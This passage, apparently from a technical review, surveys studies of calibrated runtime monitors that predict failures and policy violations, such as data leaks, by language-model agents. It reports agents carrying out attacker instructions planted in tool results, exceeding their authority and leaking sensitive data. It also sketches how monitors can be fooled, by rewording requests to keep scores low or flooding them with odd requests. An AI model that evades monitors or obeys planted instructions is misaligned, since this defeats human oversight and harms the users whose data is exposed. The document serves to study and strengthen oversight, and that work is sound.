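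The robot scores may be a poor guide to policy violations, though, because they detect unusual or uncertain behavior. In the laptop case, the agent opens a record and emails a supplier, as it does in many compliant episodes. It may also be fully confident that pasting in the record is helpful. In the closest robot example, robots confidently did the wrong thing, and a score based on changing plans detected only 44% of the failures. The vision-language model that detected most of the rest had information about the task, and a monitor for policy violations would similarly need information about the rule.

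#### Time and length

A robot works at a fixed pace, so step 40 of one towel-folding run often resembles step 40 of another. But Römer and colleagues point out that a robot that grasps an object only at the second attempt does everything afterwards later than usual, which a threshold tied to the step number can mistake for a problem. Such differences in timing are normal for a support agent, which may reach the supplier's messages at step 4 in one case and at step 9 in another, after asking the customer several questions.

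Instead, the retailer could base the threshold on what the agent has done, with one level before the agent opens a customer's record and a higher one afterwards. The false alarm limit would still hold, because each compliant episode would still produce a single number.

Episodes of different lengths cause a further problem. A band needs enough calibration runs at every step, and Römer and colleagues note that shorter runs may need padding, for instance by repeating their last score. Padding does little harm if successful runs take about the same time. But suppose 4% of the retailer's compliant episodes last longer than ten steps. After step 10, the band would be based mostly on repeated scores from simple cases that had already closed, and almost any activity might look abnormal. The alarm could sound in every long episode and still satisfy an overall limit of 5%. These episodes are likely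 to be the most complicated cases, where an interruption does the most damage.

#### Gradual and sudden failures

A robot's camera images change little from one step to the next, and many of its failures develop slowly. Römer and colleagues can therefore add up scores over 25 or 50 steps and still give some warning. The laptop case lasts only six steps, and the score at step 4 is the last one that can trigger a warning in time to prevent the leak.

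An alarm at the start of a failure is also more useful for a robot than for the retailer. A robot that misses an object can often try again, so an alarm at the moment of the miss still leaves time to help. In the retailer's case, the first clear deviation is the email itself, so raising an alarm close to the labelled start of a failure would not be enough.

#### People who try to fool the monitor

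The researchers chose the distracting objects and reworded instructions in the robot experiments without trying to defeat the monitor by keeping its score low. An attacker who tries one wording after another may find one that would never appear among the altered requests used for calibration.

Altered requests are easy to produce for a language model agent. A robotics group has to rearrange the table for each run, but the retailer can reword thousands of old enquiries and run the agent on them overnight. Those runs would prepare the monitor for ordinary customers who phrase their requests in unexpected ways.

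It would not stop someone from flooding the retailer with strange but harmless requests. If these set off the alarm, the false alarm rate could exceed its limit, and the staff who check the alarms would have less time for a real leak.

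## Agent experiments on predicting task failure

Benchmarks for language model agents grade every run, so researchers have thousands of labelled successes and failures to calibrate an alarm with. But the grades usually measure performance on the task. The monitors in the experiments below predict wrong answers, unfinished tasks or unsafe replies. None of the experiments tests a rule like the retailer's, which an agent can break while completing its task.

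### Calibrated alarms for wrong answers

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics questions (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three sets covering general, medical and multi-step factual knowledge (MMLU-Pro, MedQA and HotpotQA). An episode failed if its final answer was wrong. Two of the three agents used tools, and the third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. After each step, a second model, the verifier, estimated the probability of a correct answer. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70 over all steps. E-valuator converted their scores into a density ratio, the measure of evidence described earlier, and set a threshold on its maximum.

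The researchers calibrated on a fifth of the episodes, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. E-valuator stayed within its false alarm limit on every dataset. The table shows the results for HotpotQA with a limit of 40%.

| Alarm | False alarm rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's probability of success falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Density ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
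| Density ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The alarm in the first row uses a probability of success as if it were an error limit. Recalibrating the verifier's probabilities did not fix this, and an example from Sadhuka and colleagues shows why. Suppose a verifier gives 99% of episodes a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and both figures are perfectly calibrated. An alarm that sounds whenever the chance is 1% or less then stops about half of all successful episodes, because about half of the successes come from the low-scoring group.

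The last two rows probably overstate the benefit of the density ratio. The calibrated verifier score had a false alarm rate of only 12%, although 40% was allowed. On HotpotQA the verifier wrote its probabilities as text, so many episodes may have had the same lowest probability, and a threshold must flag either all tied episodes or none of them. The density ratio depends on the whole history of scores, which breaks many ties. Some of E-valuator's advantage may therefore come from using more of the allowed false alarm rate.

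Stopping failed episodes early also saves tokens, the units of text that a model generates. On MATH, the agent solved 57% of the problems without E-valuator and 49% with it, or 86% as many, while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have saved about as many tokens and kept 84% of the correct answers, so at this setting the monitor was only slightly better than random skipping. The best trade-off the paper mentions kept 90% of the original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

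Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with a simpler monitor that puts one calibrated threshold on the verifier's score. They used three kinds of text:

- **Mathematics:** solutions to MATH problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and by the much weaker Mistral-7B, which solved 26%.
- **Conversations:** exchanges from Anthropic's Red Teaming data, in which people tried to get harmful replies from a model.
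- **Single replies:** harmful and harmless answers from a collection called FineHarm.

The targets were wrong answers in the first case and unsafe replies in the other two. No model used tools, so none was an agent in the sense used here.

The single threshold stayed within its false alarm limit throughout. E-valuator did too, except that the version based on Ville's inequality exceeded limits of 5% and 10% with Mistral-7B. When both methods had a high-confidence guarantee, they caught similar shares of the wrong answers on MATH. E-valuator caught more of the harmful conversations than the single threshold did, but fewer of the harmful single replies.

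The choice of score mattered more than the choice of method. With a false alarm limit of 30%, the monitors caught over 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong answers when the scores came from a model trained to grade steps of mathematical reasoning, but about 50% when they came from the probabilities Mistral-7B had assigned to its own words. Similarly, the monitors caught nearly all harmful replies in FineHarm, which the verifier had been trained on, but fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations, which it had not been trained on.

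### Why the two studies disagree about speed

The two studies had opposite results on which method flags failures first. On MATH with a 30% limit, Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator flagged failing episodes after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues found that the single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through and E-valuator did so much later. Both studies tested almost the same alternative to E-valuator, a high-confidence threshold on the verifier's score, which was slower than E-valuator in the first study and faster in the second.

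Part of the disagreement may come from how the two papers calculate the average. Schirmer and colleagues include only failures that the monitor caught, which can make a monitor that catches more failures look slower, as in the earlier comparison of two monitors. Sadhuka and colleagues average the number of steps over failed episodes, but do not say how they count episodes that never set off the alarm. If they count those episodes at full length, a monitor that catches more failures will look faster.

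This cannot be the whole explanation, because on MATH the methods in the second study caught similar shares of failures and still differed in speed. The second study also used a different verifier, a newer grader of mathematical steps whose scores separated right from wrong solutions well. One very low score from a good grader may be enough for an alarm, but a weak grader gives less evidence at each step, so adding up evidence should help more. Neither study tested this by applying both measures to the same episodes with both verifiers.

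### Predicting failure from an agent's log

Huang and colleagues studied agents on longer tasks, using existing logs from four benchmarks. In WebArena an agent operates websites, in τ²-Bench it talks to simulated customers and uses tools, in SkillsBench it writes code, and in TerminalBench it types commands into a computer. A run succeeded if it passed the benchmark's final check. The logs came from 39 language models, and runs averaged between 9 and 37 steps, depending on the benchmark.

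Their monitor, PrefixGuard, processes a log as follows:

1. A parser sorts each entry into fields such as the action, the tool, the result and the status. A language model writes this parser once for each benchmark, before training.
2. A small network assigns each step to one of a limited set of event types, which it learns during training.
3. A recurrent network reads the sequence of event types and gives a risk score after every step.

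The finished PrefixGuard monitor makes no calls to a language model. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Huang and colleagues compared it with two language models that judged prefixes without training examples. On SkillsBench and TerminalBench, the judges had AUPRCs between 0.08 and 0.13, where chance is about 0.07 to 0.10. PrefixGuard reached 0.53 and 0.56.

The revised version, from September 2026, trains a separate monitor for each prediction horizon. The horizon is the number of steps before the end of a failed run during which the monitor's score should be high. Each threshold is set by ranking the scores of successful runs, with a 10% limit on false alarms. An alarm counts only if it comes before the last step of the run. Averaged over the horizons, the share of failures caught ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. The lead in the table is the share of the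 run that remains after the alarm, with missed failures counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Horizon | False alarm rate | Failures caught | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| WebArena | Unlimited | 9.1% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| τ²-Bench | Unlimited | 10.8% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
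| SkillsBench | Unlimited | 10.1% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |
| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 10.9% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

An unlimited horizon gave much more lead on every benchmark, but it caught fewer failures on three of them. On τ²-Bench, the false alarm rate exceeded the 10% limit at all six horizons, with a maximum of 13.1%. Huang and colleagues trained each monitor with three random seeds, and all three runs exceeded the limit at every horizon. These repetitions are weak evidence against the guarantee because they use the same data split. With 718 successful runs for calibration and 718 for testing, chance alone would make the measured rate vary with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so even 13.1% is about two standard deviations above the limit.

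#### What changed on WebArena

The first version reported almost no early detection on WebArena. At a realised false alarm rate of 7.9%, the alarm sounded in 28.7% of failed runs, but it sounded before the final stretch labelled as failing in only 0.7% of failed runs. Yet WebArena also had the highest AUPRC of the four benchmarks, 0.900. Prefixes from the end of a failed run were easy to rank above most others, but an alarm that late could prevent little.

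The revised version adds 1,622 runs by two newer agents to the 4,425 older ones, which raises the overall success rate from 7.9% to 22.4%. It uses 136 successful runs to set the threshold, up from roughly 28. It also counts any alarm before the last step as a detection, whereas the 0.7% figure counted only alarms before the final stretch.

With a horizon of three steps, the alarms still come late. The average lead rose only from 2.6% to 3.5% of the run. When an alarm caught a failure, about 7% of the run remained on average, or about one step in a run of 15. Most of the early detection comes from longer horizons, which the first version's alarm tests did not include.

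Some of it may also come from the mixture of agents. Going by the success rates, the older agents failed in about 92% of their runs and the newer ones in about 38%. A monitor that recognised an older agent by the style of its log could predict failure from the first step. That would work well on the benchmark but would not help a retailer that runs a single agent.

The monitor could also have learned which tasks are hard. Every task in the test data also appears in the training data, and TerminalBench has only 89 tasks for its 34,397 runs. The results therefore do not show how well the monitor would work on a new kind of task.

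#### Failures that leave no trace until the end

Some failures cannot be predicted from a log. Huang and colleagues report that 70.9% of the failures on SkillsBench arose in the final check of the agent's work, which the monitor does not see. They derive a limit on AUPRC for such cases. Let r be the share of prefixes with a positive label, and π the share of those whose logs contain any evidence of failure. If the rest look exactly like negative prefixes, then

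AUPRC ≤ π + r(1 − π)² / (1 − πr) + [rπ(1 − π)(1 − r) / (1 − πr)²] × ln(1/(πr))

The formula gives r when no positive prefix contains evidence and 1 when every one does. In the first version's tests, r was 36% on WebArena and 9% on SkillsBench. To reach its AUPRCs of 0.900 and 0.533, the monitor must have had evidence in at least 78% of the positive prefixes on WebArena and 43% on SkillsBench. But with a three-step horizon, all of these prefixes are close to the end, so the figures do not show that the evidence appears early enough to act on.

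### Reading the agent's internal activations

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, may show signs of failure before its actions do. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these activations to stop failing runs and save computation. They ran three small language models on TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 800 episodes for each pairing of model and environment. Failure again meant not completing the task.

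After each round, a logistic regression estimated the probability of failure from the activations at the end of the agent's latest action. On TextCraft, its AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. Features visible from outside the model, such as error messages and output length, predicted failure barely better than chance at that point and became useful only around the third or fourth round. By then, more than a third of the episodes had finished.

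The signal did not always come this early. On WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third, and for Llama-3.2-3B it stayed near chance for the first two rounds. The best time to stop an episode therefore depends on the model and the task.

Ruan and colleagues accordingly check each episode after every one of the first six rounds, with a separate threshold for each check. A successful episode has to pass them all, so false alarms accumulate over the rounds. To keep a chosen share of successes overall, say 90%, the method divides the permitted errors among the rounds:

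1. It considers six possible pass rates for each round, from 85% to 100%, which gives 46,656 combinations.
2. For each combination, it sets the six thresholds on a fifth of the tasks, using a high-confidence bound for each round.
3. It runs every combination on another fifth of the tasks and discards those that keep less than 92% of the successes. The extra two percentage points allow for the luck involved in picking the best of so many.
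4. From the remaining combinations, it chooses the one that saves the most tokens.

The researchers tested the result on the other three fifths of the tasks and repeated the whole procedure 20 times. The table gives the average share of tokens saved.

| Task and model | One check, keeping 90% of successes | Up to six checks, keeping 90% | Up to six checks, keeping 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
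| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

The monitors did much better than chance for all six combinations of task and model, since stopping a random tenth of the episodes at the start would also keep 90% of the successes but save only about 10% of the tokens. The savings depended on the activations. With a 95% target on WebShop, the monitor for Qwen3-1.7B saved 41.6% of tokens when it used activations and 9.9% when it used only features visible from outside the model.

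The average share of successes kept was within 2.4 percentage points of the target in every test. This result has no formal guarantee, because the search reuses its data and the high-confidence bounds cover each round separately. To get a guarantee, Ruan and colleagues propose fixing the thresholds and testing them on new episodes. Each successful episode then either passes all six checks or does not, so the binomial rule applies. To certify at 95% confidence that the thresholds keep 99% of successes, at least 299 new successful episodes are needed, and all of them must pass. This is the same minimum as for a 1% limit on false alarms.

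Testing the minimum of 299 episodes does not make certification likely. If the thresholds keep exactly 99% of successes, all 299 episodes will pass only 5% of the time. If one episode fails a check, the required number rises to 473.

The method saves fewer tokens when successful episodes are scarce. On ALFWorld, the simulated household, Qwen3-1.7B had too few successful episodes for strict thresholds, and the checks saved only 1% to 4% of tokens. Ruan and colleagues have not tested the method on new categories of task. They also computed the activations afterwards from saved episodes, so they did not measure how much reading activations would slow down a live agent.

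A retailer probably wouldn't get a similar result for leaks, even if it could read its model's activations. An agent may show from the first round that it has misunderstood a task, but in the laptop case the supplier's request doesn't arrive until step 4.

### Moving a monitor to another model

PrefixGuard and the activation monitor both learn from failed runs. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor only on healthy ones. After each step, the monitor records measurements of the agent's text, its uncertainty about the words it chose and its actions. A network predicts the next step's measurements, and a large prediction error counts as a surprise. The monitor adds up the surprises with a classical method called CUSUM:

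S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the standardised surprise at step t, and κ is a small constant that lets the total fall during normal steps. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold set from the maximum totals of healthy runs.

Dubey caused most of the failures in these tests by inserting faults into live runs. Depending on the dataset, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of runs in which the agent got stuck in a loop, but at most 20% of those in which a search returned the wrong document. On a set with 11 natural failures, it ranked failed runs at or below chance. Seven of the 11 runs had stopped without an answer, and a short program that checked for a missing answer caught all seven.

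Dubey then tested the monitor on a different agent model. The monitor had learned from healthy runs of Qwen2.5-7B, and the new runs used Llama-3.1-8B with the same plan of tasks, tools and inserted faults. The monitor's AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs brought the AUROC to 0.885, so the new runs were not unusually hard to judge.

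This is the failure of exchangeability described earlier for a model update. A new threshold alone would not have been enough. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the improvement must have come from relearning what healthy runs look like. After an update, a retailer with such a monitor would have to refit the score on some new compliant episodes and then set the threshold on others.

The monitor also performed at chance in a second transfer, from Qwen2.5-7B to the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Recalibration raised its AUROC only to 0.556, so in this case the new runs may have been hard to judge.

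#### Good ranking and almost no detections

Dubey also ran the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs published with AgentForesight, a monitor that uses a seven-billion-parameter language model to check a run after every step. Dubey excluded runs shorter than four steps, which left 1,111 healthy runs and 771 failed ones. The labels show which runs failed and the step at which each failure began, but they don't show whether the agent broke a rule.

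The monitor ranked these runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at a false alarm budget of 5% it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as a random score would. Few failed runs scored higher than nearly all healthy ones, because CUSUM needs time to add up small surprises.

In AFTraj-2K, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their onset, and the monitor caught none of these. Only 53 of the 771 failures continued for nine or more steps after onset. The monitor caught 51% of those, or about 27, which would be most of the 37 failures it caught in total. Dubey says the monitor is less accurate than AgentForesight, although it takes only 163 microseconds per step.

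One of Dubey's tests comes closer to the retailer's problem. ATBench labels whole runs as safe or unsafe, and in some of the unsafe runs the agent exceeded its authority. On the 604 runs with at least four steps, the monitor's AUROC was 0.779 and it caught 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught 51% of the runs in which the agent exceeded its authority, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information. The labels do not mark when a run became unsafe, so nobody can tell whether these alarms came in time.

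### Checks with no statistical threshold

For some failures, a program can check the agent's work directly. Dubey wrote three such checks:

- **Totals:** recompute the total in the agent's answer from the tool results it received.
- **Coverage:** confirm that the agent made every tool call the task requires.
- **Tool results:** confirm that each result has a form that the tool can return.

The table compares the first two checks with the statistical monitor on the same episodes.

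| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Totals check | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Totals and coverage checks | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these episodes, so the comparison favours them. On 120 new episodes with the checks unchanged, the first two together caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 successful runs. With 64 runs, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the unchanged checks caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms in ten successful runs. Unlike the learned monitor, the checks do not become obsolete when the model changes, because they do not depend on how a particular model usually behaves.

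However, the totals check needs the agent's answer, so it cannot warn in the middle of a run. The check on tool results can, and it raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy episodes. It caught 46% of the episodes in which Dubey had corrupted the information the agent received. In 215 of the 218 episodes it flagged, the alarm came within one step of the fault. A check of the retailer's rule would be more like the check on tool results, because the program could inspect each email before the tool sends it.

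#### Going back and trying again

A monitor can also trigger a repair. When the checks found an error, Dubey returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered information and let it continue. Dubey tested repairs on 55 episodes with wrong answers and repeated each type of repair three times.

Rerunning the agent from that step corrected 16% of the episodes. Telling it which check had failed, without giving any values, corrected 45%. Adding the values, which included the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases, corrected only 36%. Telling the agent to use its calculator corrected 28%. Dubey compared five types of repair with rerunning the agent, and only the improvement from naming the failed check remained statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons.

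Across all 120 test episodes, telling the agent which check had failed raised task success from 52% to 73%. No correct answer was made worse, because the checks had not flagged any. At the statistical monitor's 17% false alarm rate, the agent would also have redone about one in six correct runs and might have made some of them worse.

These repairs corrected answers before anyone received them. The check has to run before an irreversible action such as the retailer's email.

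A further test on 25 live episodes used alarms from the statistical monitor. Trying again corrected four out of five agents that had drifted from their goal. It did not help when a tool was broken, because the tool returned the same bad result, so the only benefit in those cases was that the run ended earlier. Agents caught in a loop stopped after 10 steps, compared with 30 before Dubey added this safeguard.

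## Agent experiments on predicting policy violations

A monitor trained on task outcomes cannot learn from a data leak in an episode where the agent still completes its task. In a smaller group of experiments, the labels mark the violation itself, such as a broken traffic law, a stove left on or sensitive data sent outside a company. Two of the monitors in these experiments output a probability of violation, calculated from a model of the agent's behaviour.

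### Probabilities from a Markov chain

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, describe a monitor that they first called Pro2Guard. It works in three steps:

1. An expert writes yes-or-no questions about the situation, including one that defines the violation. The answers at any moment form a *symbolic state*.
2. The method counts how often each state follows each other state in logged runs and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain.
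3. During a new run, the monitor computes the probability that the run will never reach a violating state. It intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

In the earlier example, the retailer's agent opened a customer's record in 600 episodes. A supplier then asked for customer details in 80 of them, and the agent leaked the record in 20 of those 80. In a chain built from these episodes, the probability of a leak would be 25% once the supplier has asked, and 80/600 × 25%, or 3.3%, when the agent has only opened the record. If the monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below 0.9, it would do so after the supplier's request, when that probability drops to 75%.

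A transition that never occurs in the logs would get a probability of zero, so in the household tasks Wang and colleagues add one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. With little data, this addition can dominate the estimate. Suppose the agent has visited a state ten times and never moved directly from it to a violation, but the expert considers four transitions possible, including one to a violation. The estimated probability of a violation at the next step is then 1/14, or about 7%.

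#### What the guarantee covers

ProbGuard has a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the logged runs, the computed probability of a safe run is within ε of the true one. With ε at ten percentage points and δ at 5%, the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each. The driving models would need between 185 and 1,016 runs each, but for a weaker guarantee that covers only the property the monitor checks.

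Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario and say they did not aim to certify the models. An error of ten percentage points would also be far too large for a retailer whose agent breaks the rule in 2% of episodes.

The guarantee isn't distribution-free, because it assumes that the next symbolic state depends only on the current one. Suppose half of all episodes never lead to a leak, each step of the other half leaks with probability 20%, and the symbolic state looks the same in both. A chain fitted to logs that end after five steps or at the first leak would have a leak probability of about 8% per step. This implies a leak within 20 steps in 81% of episodes, but the true figure is 49%. More logs of this kind would not correct the error. Wang and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover a poor choice of states.

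The retailer could still use the chain's violation probability as a risk score and set an alarm threshold from the highest score in each compliant episode. That would limit false alarms, but it would not show that the probability is accurate.

#### Household chores and traffic laws

The household agent, GPT-4o-mini, did chores in a simulated home under rules such as not leaving a lit stove unattended. The table shows the results when the monitor stopped the agent and when it instead added a warning to the agent's prompt. The last two columns compare each row with the unmonitored agent.

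| Response, and threshold on the probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs prevented | Completed runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

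The two shares in the first row add up to 100%, so every run apparently counted as either unsafe or completed. The last column is then a rough false alarm rate for the rows in which the monitor stops the agent. Cancelling 82% of runs at random would have prevented 82% of the unsafe ones, so the strictest setting, which prevented 94%, was only somewhat better than chance. Warning the agent reduced the number of completed runs far less, but that result depends on how the agent responds as well as on how well the monitor predicts.

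The driving tests used Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The monitor gave some warning in all seven scenarios with violations. Wang and colleagues measured false alarms on safe runs from six other scenarios.

| Threshold on the probability of staying safe | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.2 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 0% |
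| 0.5 | 9.3 seconds | 23.0 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 15.8 seconds | 38.7 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm in every safe run. At the setting that raised no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

Wang and colleagues call the probabilities well calibrated. Their evidence is a left-turn scenario in which the estimated collision risk rises from 47% to 57% when another vehicle has priority. The estimate moves in the right direction, but testing calibration would require comparing estimates with how often collisions occurred.

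### SafetyDrift and the kind of task

Dhodapkar and Pishori built a similar monitor, SafetyDrift, for office work. They had an agent based on Claude Sonnet do 40 tasks in a simulated environment, ten in each of four categories. They ran each task five to ten times, for a total of 357 episodes.

The state records the most sensitive data that the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An episode reaches the violated level when the agent has read sensitive data and takes an irreversible action over the network.

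This definition does not depend on what the agent sends. In the laptop case, an email with only the order number would count as a violation, because the agent had already opened the customer's record. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the definition may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

The monitor has a separate Markov chain for each task category, which it uses to find the probability of moving from the current risk level to "violated" within a set number of steps. On 72 test episodes, it detected 94.7% of violations with a false alarm rate of 11.8% and gave an average of 3.7 steps' notice. Claude Haiku, judging each action separately, detected 52.6% with a false alarm rate of 38.2%. Showing it the three latest actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%. However, Haiku was asked to judge whether an action was itself a violation, and it was not given the violation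 rate for each task category.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent left unsupervised for long enough will eventually commit a violation. This conclusion holds for any finite chain in which every state can lead to a violation, however small the probability, so it reflects the model more than the behavior of agents. In the data, 86 of the 90 system administration episodes ended without a violation.

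#### An alarm that ignores the agent

The violations were spread very unevenly over the categories:

| Category | Episodes | Episodes with a violation | Estimated probability of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% from any level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% from any level |
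| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% from any level |

An alarm could ignore the agent's behavior and use only the task category, sounding before the first step of every communication or data-handling task and never in the other two categories. Based on these counts, it would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raise 20 false alarms in 171 compliant episodes (11.7%).

The match is even closer on the test set. Dhodapkar and Pishori put a fifth of the episodes in it and kept the proportions of categories and violations the same. The 38 violating test episodes should therefore include 20 from communication and 16 from data handling, and the 34 compliant ones should include four from data handling. The category rule would catch 36 of the 38 violations and raise false alarms on four of the 34 compliant episodes, which matches the reported rates of 94.7% and 11.8%.

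The table suggests why. Dhodapkar and Pishori find the best trade-off at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5. Every level in data handling is above that range and every level in the two technical categories is far below it, so whether the monitor raises an alarm depends almost entirely on the category. A chain that also used the previous risk level predicted the next level more accurately (81.6% instead of 75.3%), but its detection and false alarm rates were the same.

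The average notice of 3.7 steps does not strengthen the result, because an alarm before the first step gives more notice. A retailer's support agent also works in only one category, so the rule would raise an alarm in every episode or in none. The retailer needs a monitor that separates leaks from innocent emails within that category. Data handling is the only category here with many violating and many compliant episodes, but its share of the test set would contain only four compliant ones.

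Dhodapkar and Pishori split the data by episode and describe no grouping by task, so runs of the same task almost certainly appeared in both the training and test data. Even for a task with only five runs, the chance that a test episode had no other run of its task in the training data would be about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The results therefore don't show how the monitor would perform on a new task, let alone a new category.

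A small follow-up with Claude Haiku as the agent is consistent with this reading. In 19 episodes, Haiku committed violations in all communication tasks, 60% of data-handling tasks and no technical tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest that task structure drives the violations more than the choice of model does.

### Three ways for a good ranking to fail

Gao audited monitors that read a model's internal activations, fixing the thresholds before looking at the test data and counting errors per case instead of per step. One of the four settings was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool's result contains an instruction planted by an attacker. After the agent, Qwen2.5-7B, had read the planted instruction, each monitor predicted whether the agent would carry it out.

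The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt sets off the alarm, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt does. Of 82 test cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, so 31 counted in both groups. Gao set the thresholds on 100 other cases, using the binomial rule at 95% confidence.

| What the monitor reads | False alarms at the 5% setting | Detections at the 5% setting | False alarms at the 10% setting | Detections at the 10% setting |
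|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible history | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations at the last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Both of these | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Average activations over the request | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

The monitor in the last row ranked individual attempts best, with an AUROC of 0.922, but it detected no violations at the 5% setting. A few high-scoring safe attempts can cause this. For example, if 8% of safe attempts scored above every violation and the rest scored below, AUROC would be 0.92, but any threshold that kept false alarms to 5% would miss every violation. More calibration data would not help, because the highest scores do not separate violations from safe attempts.

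The other three monitors failed differently. Their thresholds for a 10% limit gave false alarm rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. Each threshold was the fifth-largest of 100 maxima, which should give a rate of about 5% on average. For the monitor that reads the last token, Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms in 75 cases would happen 0.17% of the time if calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. Gao calls this a failure of *transport*, meaning that the threshold does not carry over to the new cases.

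That calculation assumes the cases are independent, but several cases can share a user task. Gao used different user tasks for calibration and testing, so a few unusual tasks might have produced the excess. Either way, new requests would trigger far more alarms than the retailer would expect from its calibration set.

ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent operates customer-management software through a browser, illustrates a lack of calibration *support*. AUROC was 0.874, but the 23 independent compliant cases were too few to set a threshold even for a 10% limit. Without a threshold the alarm never sounded, and Gao does not count the resulting zero false alarms as a success. The test's label was task failure, so even a valid threshold would not have limited errors in predicting policy violations.

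These failures need different remedies. A retailer with too few compliant episodes can collect more. If its monitor's highest scores do not separate leaks from compliant episodes, the retailer needs a better monitor. If the threshold does not work on new episodes, the retailer has to recalibrate it on episodes like those.

#### How much the audit can support

Before testing on AgentDojo, Gao set a minimum of 40 cases with an unsafe attempt. The test produced 38, so Gao labels the result insufficiently supported. When an alarm detects none of the 38, its true detection rate could be as high as about 9%, which would still be poor. Results in the middle of the range are less certain. Detecting 20 of the 38 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to 69%. The false alarm rates don't depend on the number of unsafe cases.

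The number of attempts per case also affects the detection rate. When Gao recalculated with one attempt per case, the monitor that reads the visible history caught five of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting, compared with two of 38 with ten attempts. A retailer that runs its agent once per request therefore can't assume that the detection rate in the main result applies to its own system.

Activation monitors did better in the other two settings, where the task was to predict high-stakes inputs and refusals rather than rule-breaking by an agent. Combining activations with visible text gave AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 and caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% setting. Activations helped even though they contain no information beyond the input a fixed model computes them from. They can make that information easier for a small monitor to use.

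The monitor with the highest AUROC can be the wrong choice. In the refusal setting, Gao retrained a monitor to optimize it for false alarm rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting the detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and the false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao treats this result as exploratory because the test results were already known, and a similar attempt at 5% made detection much worse.

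### Limits on single actions

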